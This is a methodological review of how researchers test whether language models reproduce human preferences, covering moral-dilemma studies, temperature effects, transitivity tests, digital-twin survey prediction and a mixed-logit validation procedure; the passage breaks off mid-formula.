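A comparison of eight patient profiles suggests another mechanism. Each patient was 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human respondents generally put age before drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently chose the patient who drank less, regardless of age or health. A model that decides by one attribute and uses the others only to break ties has almost no variance in its choices. Because no difference in the other attributes can outweigh a difference in the first, its choices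 rank the patients but give no finite trade-off to compare with the human one.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model rewrite the posts so that LLMs would be less likely to recognise them. The resulting dataset had 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and measured the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers.

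Of the ten models that Russo and colleagues tested, OpenAI's had the smallest average gaps, at 23 to 25 percentage points. The gap was small when people agreed and grew as they disagreed, reaching about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most contested dilemmas. Russo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to capture the diversity of human judgments.

That conclusion is right, but the pattern is little evidence of the cause. A chooser that always gave the majority's answer would have a gap equal to the size of the minority, which is about 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when 55% do. The study has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so this chooser's average gap would be about 25 points. A chooser that flipped a coin on every dilemma would also average about 25 points, but its gap would be smallest on the contested dilemmas and largest on the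 clear ones. The models' results resemble those of the majority-follower, except that the models divide their answers somewhat on contested dilemmas.

The models' reasons were concentrated too. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 6% of people's. It is hard to say how much of this concentration is peculiar to LLMs, because one person who explained the same dilemma 32 times would probably repeat herself too. The study compares one model with many commenters and has no repeated answers from any one of them.

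Two of its other results fit the variance split. Taking each answer from a randomly chosen model adds variance between choosers, and it gave the smallest gap of the standard methods, at 22 points. Giving the models varied value profiles, drawn from values that people had mentioned for dilemmas on the same topic, reduced the average gap to 8 points, and the gap on the most contested dilemmas from 31 points to 5. Demographic descriptions did not help, with gaps of 27 to 29 points. The value profiles came from the same collection of human explanations, which may have favoured the method. The study also doesn't test whether any profile judges a series of dilemmas as one real commenter would.

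None of these three studies compares base models with their post-trained versions, so they cannot show how much of the concentration comes from post-training. Dickerson and colleagues did train four open models further on decisions by 132 people, who could choose a patient or ask for a coin flip. None of the four models had asked for a coin flip before this training, and all did so often afterwards, but usually not in the same cases as the people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not ask for one in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

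### Why raising the temperature adds noise and not people

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people. They argue that in practice users will put many questions to a single system, so its distribution of answers matters. The comparison is a reasonable test of choice shares, but it can't distinguish a model that represents disagreement from one that answers at random in the right proportions. A model that fails the test may also pass it at a higher temperature.

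A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score. If the answer is a single token and A's score exceeds B's by d, the probability of A at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

Suppose that a researcher uses two personas equally often, and that d is 2 for the first and −2 for the second.

| Temperature | First persona picks A | Second persona picks A | Variance within personas | Variance between personas |
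|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.197 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 0.248 | 0.002 |

The total variance is 0.25 in every row, but a higher temperature turns disagreement between the personas into noise within each of them. When all the personas favour the same option, a higher temperature increases the total variance and can even move their probabilities further apart. But it can't push any of those probabilities past 50%, so it never makes a persona prefer the minority's option.

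A single model without personas can match the share of people who choose an option exactly and still not represent any of those people. If the model picks A 99% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 80% of people pick A, raising the temperature to 3.3 will make the shares equal. The variance will also match, at 0.16, but the model's will come entirely from random sampling. Asked the same question twice, the model will change its answer 32% of the time. If a second question has the same probabilities, the model will pick A in both 64% of the time, whereas 80% of people will pick A in both if the same people always prefer it.

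When a model writes out its reasoning before choosing, temperature also affects which reasons it produces, so the formula no longer describes the final choice. Different runs may then reach different conclusions for different reasons. But if each question is asked in a separate run, a point of view from one run doesn't carry over to the next question the way a person's lasting tastes do.

In the kidney study, GPT-4o still gave the same answer in all ten runs for 12 of the 14 scenarios at a temperature of 2, presumably because its scores were so far apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, chose almost at random at that temperature when it compared the eight patient profiles. Each profile won between 46% and 53% of its comparisons, whereas at a temperature of 1 the best profile won all of its comparisons and the worst won 1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish at a temperature of 2.

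Russo and colleagues found that every model came closer to human shares at a temperature of 1 than at 0. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap fell from 34 points to 25. Noise alone would produce some of this improvement. At a temperature near 0, the model gives practically the same verdict every time, so its gap is at least the share of people who gave the less common verdict. Occasionally switching verdicts at random can reduce that gap.

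Reasoning can also affect the spread of a model's answers. When Moon and colleagues had models write background assumptions about each respondent before answering, the models' answers moved further from the human distributions, and stricter instructions for the assumptions increased the gap. The researchers suggest that writing the assumptions commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers. This is plausible, but their measures combine several kinds of error, and they do not report whether the spread became smaller.

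### Repeatable answers without stable trade-offs

Repeating a prompt shows only how a model responds to that prompt, so a model that gives the same answer every time does not necessarily have firm preferences. If it is making a stable trade-off, its answer should also stay the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent model in the first kidney experiment, going against its usual answer only 0.2% of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, Llama's preferred patient changed in 2 of the 14 scenarios and Claude 3.5 Haiku's changed in 5. Removing earlier questions and answers from the prompt also changed the preferred patient in 2 scenarios for Llama and 5 for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferred patient didn't change in either test.

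Removing the record also affected priorities. With it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku prioritised drinking over age, and without it they prioritised age. Without the record, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro always picked whoever was labelled patient A when comparing a young heavy drinker with an old light drinker of the same health, so their variance under repetition was zero. A researcher who always labelled the younger patient A would have concluded that these models prioritised age over drinking, and one who always labelled the older patient A would have concluded the opposite.

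*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a more basic property, transitivity. If a model judges X morally worse than Y and Y worse than Z, it should judge X worse than Z. Without transitivity, no ranking, let alone a set of trade-offs, can represent the model's choices.

Wasson and colleagues used seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two violations in a sentence each, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. The seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers grouped existing vignettes into six blocks by how serious people had rated them. They presented each pair in both orders within each block, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models.

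The model had to reply "1" or "2", and the study read the probabilities it gave to these two tokens as its first output instead of sampling answers. The same prompt always returns the same probabilities with this method, so none of the instability the study found comes from random sampling.

They checked each set against three models of transitive choice. The weak utility model requires a single ranking of the violations. In every pair, the AI model must have at least a 50% probability of picking the higher-ranked violation as worse. The high certainty model raises this threshold to 90%. The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings, with a new one drawn for each choice. A population of people who each had a fixed ranking and made no errors would also satisfy this third model.

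| Model | Single ranking, 50% | Single ranking, 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 sets | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

In 47 of the 60 sets, then, no population of consistent people could have produced the model's probabilities, however much those people disagreed. A single ranking fitted more often, but it rarely stayed the same when the order of the situations changed. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 comparisons (six blocks for each model). In one block, Grok rated the violation of physical care the worst of the seven in the original order and second from last in the reversed order. Even GPT-5.2, the most decisive model, gave the same result in both orders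 in only three of its six blocks.

### An average ranking that matches no set

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, as researchers often do before comparing a model with people. Four of the five models now satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture model, and only Llama 4 still failed. All four ranked violating physical care as worst and violating loyalty as least bad, as most people had done in an earlier study, and they differed only slightly in how they ranked the other principles.

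For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched the ranking in none of the 12 separate sets. (The paper's text names GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but its table shows that GPT-5.2's ranking matched its averaged ranking exactly in both orders of the fourth block.) Gemini's averaged probabilities also fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its separate sets did.

A small invented example shows how averaging can do this. The percentages are the probabilities that a model judges the first violation worse.

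| | X against Y | Y against Z | X against Z | Ranking from worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | None, because the choices run in a circle |
| Second set | 40% | 60% | 90% | Y, X, Z |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 65% | X, Y, Z |

No mixture of rankings can produce the first set. If 90% of the rankings put X above Y and 90% put Y above Z, at least 80% must do both and so put X above Z. In the first set, X is chosen over Z only 40% of the time. Yet the average of the two sets easily meets this condition, and it gives a ranking that appears in neither set. If each set fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, so averaging can hide a failure on this test but can't create one. When the test is for a single ranking, averaging can either create or destroy transitivity.

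Averaging one model's answers across wordings and topics applies the representative-agent fallacy to a single model. Each set of answers takes the place of a person in a sample, and the average describes a chooser that matches none of the sets. If that average matches the human ranking, this is even weaker evidence of shared preferences than a match between one stable chooser and the human average, because the model's average, like the human one, may not describe any actual chooser.

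The separate sets are more consistent than the failures suggest. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices (0.24%) fit a single ranking, yet 60% of the models' sets did. The tests are also strict, because there are 35 ways to pick three of the seven principles, and a set fails if even one of these trios forms a circle, even when a probability is barely on the wrong side of 50%. Both of GPT-5.2's failures came from a single circle involving authority, emotional care and loyalty. People's moral judgments also change with the order of questions. No human respondents took the same test, so the study cannot show that the models are less stable than people.

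A model whose choices differ between the six blocks is not necessarily inconsistent, because the blocks contain different stories. Harming an animal may be worse than disrespecting a judge in one pair of stories and less bad in another. The averaged ranking may also partly reflect severity, since people had rated the violations of physical care as more serious than those of loyalty in every block. The changes after reversing the order are more troubling, because the stories stay the same.

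Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the probability of a first token measures the strength of a preference. The token comes before any reasoning, and they cite evidence that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. They ran all five models with reasoning switched off and had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, whose token probabilities aren't available. A model whose first tokens are inconsistent might give consistent answers after reasoning, or it might reason its way to whichever answer the order of the options had already made likely. To find out, researchers would have to collect full answers from reasoning models, repeat each question several times, and present the options in both orders.

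## Predicting the average answer and predicting the person

A model's average answers can look human even when no single set of its answers does. A more demanding test gives the model a persona based on a real respondent and compares its prediction with what that respondent said. But a model can score well on this test just by predicting each item's mean for everyone. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the models' success in four datasets comes from predicting averages and how much comes from predicting how each person differs from the average.

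### The four parts of an answer

They split each answer into four parts. The item mean is the average answer to that question. The person signal is someone's stable tendency to answer higher or lower than other people on all questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of an answer that the item mean and person signal don't explain, such as a dislike of camping in someone who rates most things highly. Noise is whatever changes when the researcher asks again.

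The table shows the parts for two people who rate concerts and camping from 0 to 100 on two occasions. The numbers are invented.

| | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise, first time | First answer | Noise, second time | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, concerts | 50 | +5 | +20 | +4 | 79 | −4 | 71 |
| Ines, camping | 40 | +5 | −20 | +6 | 31 | −6 | 19 |
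| Paul, concerts | 50 | −5 | −20 | −4 | 21 | +4 | 29 |
| Paul, camping | 40 | −5 | +20 | −6 | 49 | +6 | 61 |

Ines's two ratings average 75 for concerts and 25 for camping. These are 25 points above the concert mean and 15 below the camping mean, so her person signal is +5, the average of the two deviations. Subtracting it from each deviation leaves +20 for concerts and −20 for camping. The noise cancels exactly in this example but wouldn't in real data, so Ahn and colleagues estimate how much each part varies across all respondents instead of calculating the parts of a single answer.

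*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, then asked them 88 of the questions again. The survey took each person almost two and a half hours. It was designed to build "digital twins", LLMs that stand in for particular people after reading their earlier answers.

On the 49 repeated questions that suited the analysis, noise accounts for 38.8% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean, and stable signal for the other 61.2%. Only 6.4 points of that 61.2% come from the person signal, while 54.8 come from the person-by-item signal. Knowing that someone tends to give high answers therefore helps little in predicting her answer to a particular question.

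### Scoring the deviations

To score a model without rewarding it for the item mean, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer from both the person's answer and the prediction:

d = answer − item mean, and d̂ = prediction − item mean.

De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between d and d̂ over all respondents and questions. A model that predicts the item mean for everyone has a d̂ of zero throughout, so it scores zero, however small its average error. Because the score is a correlation, a model that predicted every difference between people at half its real size would still score 100%.

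Noise limits how high the score can go. Let S be the variance of the stable signal and N the variance of the noise. A person's two answers have only the stable signal in common, so their correlation is S / (S + N), which is 0.612 in Twin-2K-500. A predictor that matched the stable signal exactly would have a *squared* correlation of S / (S + N) with either answer. The test-retest ceiling on de-meaned R² is therefore 61.2%, unless a model can predict the noise.

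The item-mean baseline is a simple predictor, used for comparison, that predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of other respondents' answers. Ahn and colleagues keep a person's own answer out of that average by dividing the respondents into five groups and predicting each group's answers from the other four.

They also tested the models by reassigning each person's predictions to someone else in the same study. If a model's score came only from the questions, it would stay about the same. In one dataset, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 random reassignments, so the model had captured something about the individuals.

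### Results in four datasets

That dataset comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), for which Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 respondents to take part in 19 new studies. Ahn and colleagues call the dataset the Megastudy. SocSci210 contains 210 social science experiments. Its developers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 170 of them and held back the other 40 for testing. The fourth dataset, ANES, is a political survey from the 2016 US election, with GPT-3's predictions for four questions.

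| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² | Spread of predictions relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| SocSci210, held-back studies | Fine-tuned Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Its definition varies slightly between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last column gives the median, across questions, of the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to the human answers' standard deviation.

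The baseline beats the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In Twin-2K-500, the model's de-meaned R² is about 9% of the ceiling. The model recovers roughly a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal, which is much larger. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recover 58% of the person-by-item signal. They could hardly recover more, because earlier answers are noisy too. Once the person signal is removed, only 59% of what remains is stable (54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5)). Inconsistency in people's answers therefore doesn't explain the model's failure to predict this signal.

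In ANES, GPT-3's predictions vary about as much as people's answers do, and its de-meaned R² is the highest of the four. But the R² differs widely by question, from 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification to 5% for interest in politics and practically zero for patriotism. Four questions are also too few to show that a model's predictions generally vary as much as people's answers.

The Megastudy showed no sign that newer models do better. With default settings, GPT-4.1 had a de-meaned R² of 3.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and GPT-5 2.2%.

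### Matching the spread without matching the people

Making predictions more varied can correct for too little variation, but it helps to predict individuals only if the added variation matches how those individuals actually differ.

The reason is clearest with squared errors. Suppose that a model gets every item mean right. Let the standard deviation of people's answers to a question be 1, let that of the model's predictions be s, and let r be the correlation between the two. The average squared error is then

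1 + s² − 2rs.

Predicting the item mean for everyone gives s = 0 and an error of 1. A model does better than this only if s is less than 2r, and it does best when s equals r. A model with little information about people should therefore make predictions that differ little from the average.

In the Megastudy, r is about 0.24 after subtracting the model's own average prediction for each question, and s is typically 0.63. The formula gives an error of about 1.10, which is worse than the baseline. Reducing the spread to 0.24 would lower the error to 0.94. So although GPT-4.1's predictions vary much less than people's answers do, they still vary too much given how weakly they correlate with those answers. The figures in the table use absolute errors for ratings, so this calculation is only a guide to them, but it helps explain how GPT-3 could match the human spread in ANES and still do worse than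 the baseline.

Fine-tuning can widen the spread of a model's predictions without raising r. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce respondents' earlier answers, then tested it on the new studies. The median spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human value. But according to Ahn and colleagues, the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in people's deviations. The typical distance between its average predictions and the human item means also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In Twin-2K-500, light fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 mini raised the spread from 58% to 72% of the human value, while the person-by-item signal recovered fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

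Both fine-tuned models made more varied predictions, but the variation was less related to the differences between the people. The shuffled predictions for Ines, Paul and Ravi were an extreme case of this. A researcher who checked only the spread would have judged both fine-tuned models an improvement.

These two attempts don't show that fine-tuning must fail. In SocSci210, one version of the fine-tuned Qwen model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the experiments used in its training, compared with 1.5% for an untuned GPT-4o mini. But on the 40 experiments held back from training, it scored 0.7% and GPT-4o mini scored 1.8%. The training seems to have taught it how different people answered particular questions, which didn't help it with new ones.

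### Two verdicts on the same digital twins

Toubia and colleagues concluded that their digital twins predict individual behaviour well, while Peng and colleagues found a weak relation between the same people and their twins. Most of the contradiction comes from how the two teams scored the twins.

For a question with two options, Toubia and colleagues count a prediction as 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 if it does not. For a numerical question, accuracy is

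1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale.

The twins averaged 71.7% on this score. People who answered again a few weeks later matched their own first answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, so the twins reached almost 88% of human consistency. Random guessing scored 59.2%, but the researchers did not report what the item mean would score. Ahn and colleagues closely reconstructed the evaluation and found that the item-mean baseline reached 92.6% of human consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

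Peng and colleagues reported accuracy too, but for each of 164 outcomes they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. Predicting the same answer for everyone cannot raise this correlation. The average correlation was 0.197, which they describe as comparable to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Each team could have reached the other's verdict by using the other's measure. The twins' accuracy in the new studies was 74.8%, slightly higher than in Twin-2K-500, and the de-meaned R² of 5.3% in Twin-2K-500 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.23. The studies also used different questions and different versions of GPT-4.1, but neither difference is needed to explain why one verdict was favourable and the other was not.

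In the Megastudy, respondents rated how much they felt a lack of control. When the twins received the full set of earlier answers instead of demographics alone, their correlation with people rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but their accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907. The richer personas made the twins much better at distinguishing people who felt in control from people who did not. Accuracy can therefore hide success at telling people apart as well as failure.

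### The claim of 85% accuracy

The best-known claim that LLMs can simulate individuals comes from a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the simulations replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by people's consistency when they answered again two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. Simulations that used only demographics reached about 70% on the same scale.

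The original evaluation had no baseline that ignored the person, so readers could not tell how much of the 85% came from predicting common answers. Peng and colleagues add that the data were not public and that it was unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The project also reported high correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person, and predicting the average answer to each question does well on that measure. In the Megastudy, such correlations averaged 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for the average answer of everyone else.

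*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of the project's paper. It shows how much interviews and survey answers improve on predictions from demographics alone. The table gives its results on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The last column divides each accuracy score by the consistency of people's own answers.

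| Predictor | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% | 100% |

A model given only demographics scores 76% on the relative scale, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But adding both interview and survey answers closes about 65% of the gap between the demographics-only model and people's own consistency. This is the strongest evidence that LLMs can do more than predict averages.

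It conflicts with the results of Ahn and colleagues less than it may seem to. The General Social Survey asks about many social and political attitudes, and the twins in Twin-2K-500 also did best on political attitudes. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for real money. For research on trade-offs, that failure matters more than success with attitudes, because players must choose between outcomes that cost them something.

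### Is the item-mean baseline unfair?

The baseline uses human answers to the question the model is tested on, and the model has never seen those answers. Ahn and colleagues note that Jia and colleagues left majority-answer baselines out of their evaluation for this reason. The objection is sound when a researcher is choosing a method for a survey that nobody has run, because there are no average answers to use.

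Here, the baseline shows how high accuracy can get without any information about the person. Accuracy can also be high when the baseline uses no human answers. When Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an empty persona, its accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 74.8% when it had a person's full survey record. With demographics alone, its accuracy was 74.6%, which was not statistically significantly different from the result with the full record.

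De-meaned R² doesn't depend on beating the baseline either. Ahn and colleagues repeated the calculation for the Megastudy after subtracting the model's average from its predictions, so that getting the human average wrong would not lower the score. The score rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

The objection does limit what we can conclude when a model loses to the baseline. The model's predictions may contain some information about individuals and still lose because they get the averages wrong or vary too much. The reassignment test showed that GPT-4.1's predictions did contain such information, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have revealed.

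### What the personas contain

The model may have too little information. Someone's age, personality and financial literacy may be unrelated to how she will answer a question on camping. Ahn and colleagues tested the records with ridge regression, a linear method that limits the weight put on any one variable. For each question, they fitted the regression to some respondents' records and answers, then used it to predict the answers of others.

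| Predictor using the survey records | De-meaned R², Megastudy | De-meaned R², Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Ridge regression | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information about people's deviations as the LLM extracted. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the same question, so the gap does not prove that the LLM read the records badly. Even the regression reached only a quarter of the ceiling in Twin-2K-500, so much of the stable signal may be missing from the records or detectable only by a more flexible method.

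The model also did better on questions about policy. On ten questions about respondents' own support for policies, it recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The records include party and political ideology, which are obviously relevant to policies but much less so to, say, a probability puzzle. Ahn and colleagues say this comparison cannot show whether the personas lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. Running the regression separately on each set of questions would help, because if it succeeded where the model failed, that would show the information was there.

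More detail helps a little. In the Megastudy, de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. When Abdel Haq and colleagues added attitudes to GPT-5.4's prompts, the gain was also small at best. If missing information is the main problem, better interviews may solve it, as Park and colleagues' results suggest for social attitudes. Even then, a match with average answers would not establish shared preferences, since a model can match the average without predicting how people differ.

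### When a researcher needs only averages

Someone who wants to know a population's average answer doesn't need to predict individual answers, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. Inaccurate predictions of individuals don't rule out this use, but the averages still have to be right.

In the Megastudy, questions with higher average human answers usually had higher average predictions too, with a correlation of 0.77. But the average answers of twins and people differed by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking only ten people would produce about as large an error. Some averages are much further off. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of their twins did.

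Differences between experimental groups may be easier to reproduce. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated headlines that favoured their own side about 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. The difference was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Google's Gemma 2 and practically zero for a small Llama model. Adding an AI-generated accuracy label had a small effect on people's ratings, which GPT-5.2 came close to matching and the Llama model greatly exaggerated. This supports using GPT-5.2 for these averages, but Hoq and Weninger needed the human data to find out which of the three models to trust.

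Accurate averages are not enough for research on how answers relate to each other. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) observes that most uses of survey data concern such relationships. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared correlations between opinions in real and simulated answers to an international survey. The median strength of the correlations was 0.13 among people, 0.48 in answers by Claude Opus 5 and 0.70 in answers by Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher using the simulated answers could therefore estimate average trust in the police and average satisfaction with democracy correctly, but greatly overestimate how strongly the two are correlated.

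## How differences between people should enter validation

In a validation study, the researcher has to account for differences between people when she words the claim and plans the survey, because she cannot recover them later from averages. The procedure has six steps, and an invented survey about pay and holidays shows what each one adds.

### Wording the claim

Someone who reports that a model has "human preferences" may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

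| Claim about the model | Data needed from people | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts average answers | One answer per person | Wrong choice shares on new questions |
| It reproduces the distribution of answers | Several linked answers per person | Wrong combinations of answers |
| It predicts individuals | Several linked answers and some repeats | Predictions no better than the average answer |
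| It makes trade-offs that people make | Several linked answers with varied attributes | A trade-off that few people share |

### Asking each person several questions

Suppose 400 people, split equally into two camps, choose between job offers that add to their present pay or holiday. In the logit, the pay camp gives a weight of 3 to each extra 100 euros a month and a weight of 1 to each extra week of holiday a year, so its members would give up 33 euros a month for an extra week of holiday. The holiday camp has the two weights swapped, so its members would give up 300 euros. Everyone answers the same three questions twice, a few weeks apart.

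An AI model answers the same questions many times, and its choices fit a logit with a weight of 0.54 on both attributes.

| Option A or option B | Pay camp picks A | Holiday camp picks A | All people pick A | AI model picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros or 1 week | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 euros or 1 week | 99% | 27% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 euros or 2 weeks | 73% | 1% | 37% | 37% |

The model matches every choice share. In its choices, a week is worth 100 euros a month, the same value that people's mean weights of 2 and 2 imply, so it would pass the usual comparisons of both shares and trade-offs.

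When the first question is repeated, a person changes her answer 21% of the time and the AI model 50% of the time. Lasting disagreement, τ, is therefore 0.58 among the people and zero among the model's runs.

People's preferences can also change between the two sittings. If one person in ten switched camps, 27% of people would change their answer to the first question instead of 21%, and a researcher who assumed fixed weights would mistake the extra changes for noise. To separate preference changes from noise, she can repeat some questions within a sitting and others weeks later. Adding 50 euros to both offers makes a repeat harder to recognise without affecting the choice, at least if utility is a weighted sum. A gap between the model and people also matters less if people's own preferences drift that far in a month.

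### Estimating the human distribution

CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model* explains that researchers seldom have enough choices from each person to estimate everyone's weights separately. They therefore fit a mixed logit to all the answers together.

Let b be a set of weights, f(b | θ) the distribution of weights in the population, and P(y_it | b) the logit probability of person i's answer to question t. The likelihood of all her answers is

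L_i(θ) = ∫ [ ∏_t P(y_it | b) ] f(b | θ) db.

The product is inside the integral because the same set of weights applies to all her answers. Given those weights, her answers are independent, as NYU Stern's *Mixed Logit Models* notes. The researcher multiplies the likelihoods of all respondents and finds the θ that maximizes the result. The integral usually has no exact solution, so software approximates it by simulation, as SAS's *Mixed Logit Model* describes. The software draws many sets of weights from f, calculates the probability of the person's answers under each set, and averages these probabilities.

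When opinion is split, a latent-class model may fit better. It assumes a small number of classes, each with its own weights b_c and share of the population π_c, and replaces the integral with a sum:

L_i = Σ_c π_c ∏_t P(y_it | b_c).

Someone in the pay camp has a 0.88 × 0.99 × 0.27 = 23.5% probability of picking A in the first two questions and B in the third. For someone in the holiday camp, the probability is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.99 = 3.2%. Since the camps are equally large, the likelihood of these answers from a person whose camp is unknown is the average, about 13.4%. The probability that a person who gives these answers belongs to the pay camp is 23.5 / (23.5 + 3.2), or 88%, and it rises to 98% if she gives the same answers again.

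With six answers from each of the 400 people, the expected log-likelihood is about −1,608 for the single-chooser model and −1,059 for the two-class model, so the two-class model fits far better. With only one answer per person, the two models would fit equally well.

The result depends on the distribution the researcher assumes. According to *MixDPO* (2026), under mild conditions, a mixed logit with a flexible enough distribution can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. A single bell curve is not always flexible enough, because it cannot have two peaks. The paper mentions latent classes and mixtures of normal distributions as ways to represent separate groups. A careful researcher fits several distributions, checks which one best predicts the answers of people she left out of the fitting, and reports whether her conclusion depends on the choice of distribution.

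### Locating the model among people

The next step is to estimate the AI model's preference weights from the same questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that a language model's rule for choosing a single token is exactly a logit, with the token scores as utilities. Researchers can read the scores directly if the model's parameters are public. Otherwise, they can sample repeated answers.

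Since the size of the fitted weights depends on noise, it is better to compare trade-offs. On a logarithmic scale, the camps' values of 33 and 300 euros are equally far from the model's 100. Suppose now that the members of each camp differ a little, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the natural logarithm of their trade-offs. (This changes the choice shares by about one percentage point at most.) For the whole population, the mean is then the logarithm of 100 and the standard deviation is 1.17. The standardised distance is

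D = |ln(model's trade-off) − mean of ln(people's trade-offs)| / standard deviation.

Local density is the share of people whose trade-offs are close to the model's. In the table, "close" means within 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, which for the model is 74 to 135 euros.

| Value of a week of holiday | Standardised distance | People close to it, two camps | People close to it, one bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
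| 33 euros, centre of the pay camp | 0.94 | 27% | 13% |
| 100 euros, AI model | 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 300 euros, centre of the holiday camp | 0.94 | 27% | 13% |

The AI model appears more typical by distance than the people at the centre of either camp, yet hardly anyone shares its trade-off. Distance is misleading here because it uses only the mean and the spread, and the mean lies in the gap between the camps. The last column shows the local density if the researcher fits a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. That density is also wrong, because the curve implies that many people are in the gap.

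With several trade-offs, the distance becomes

D² = (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ),

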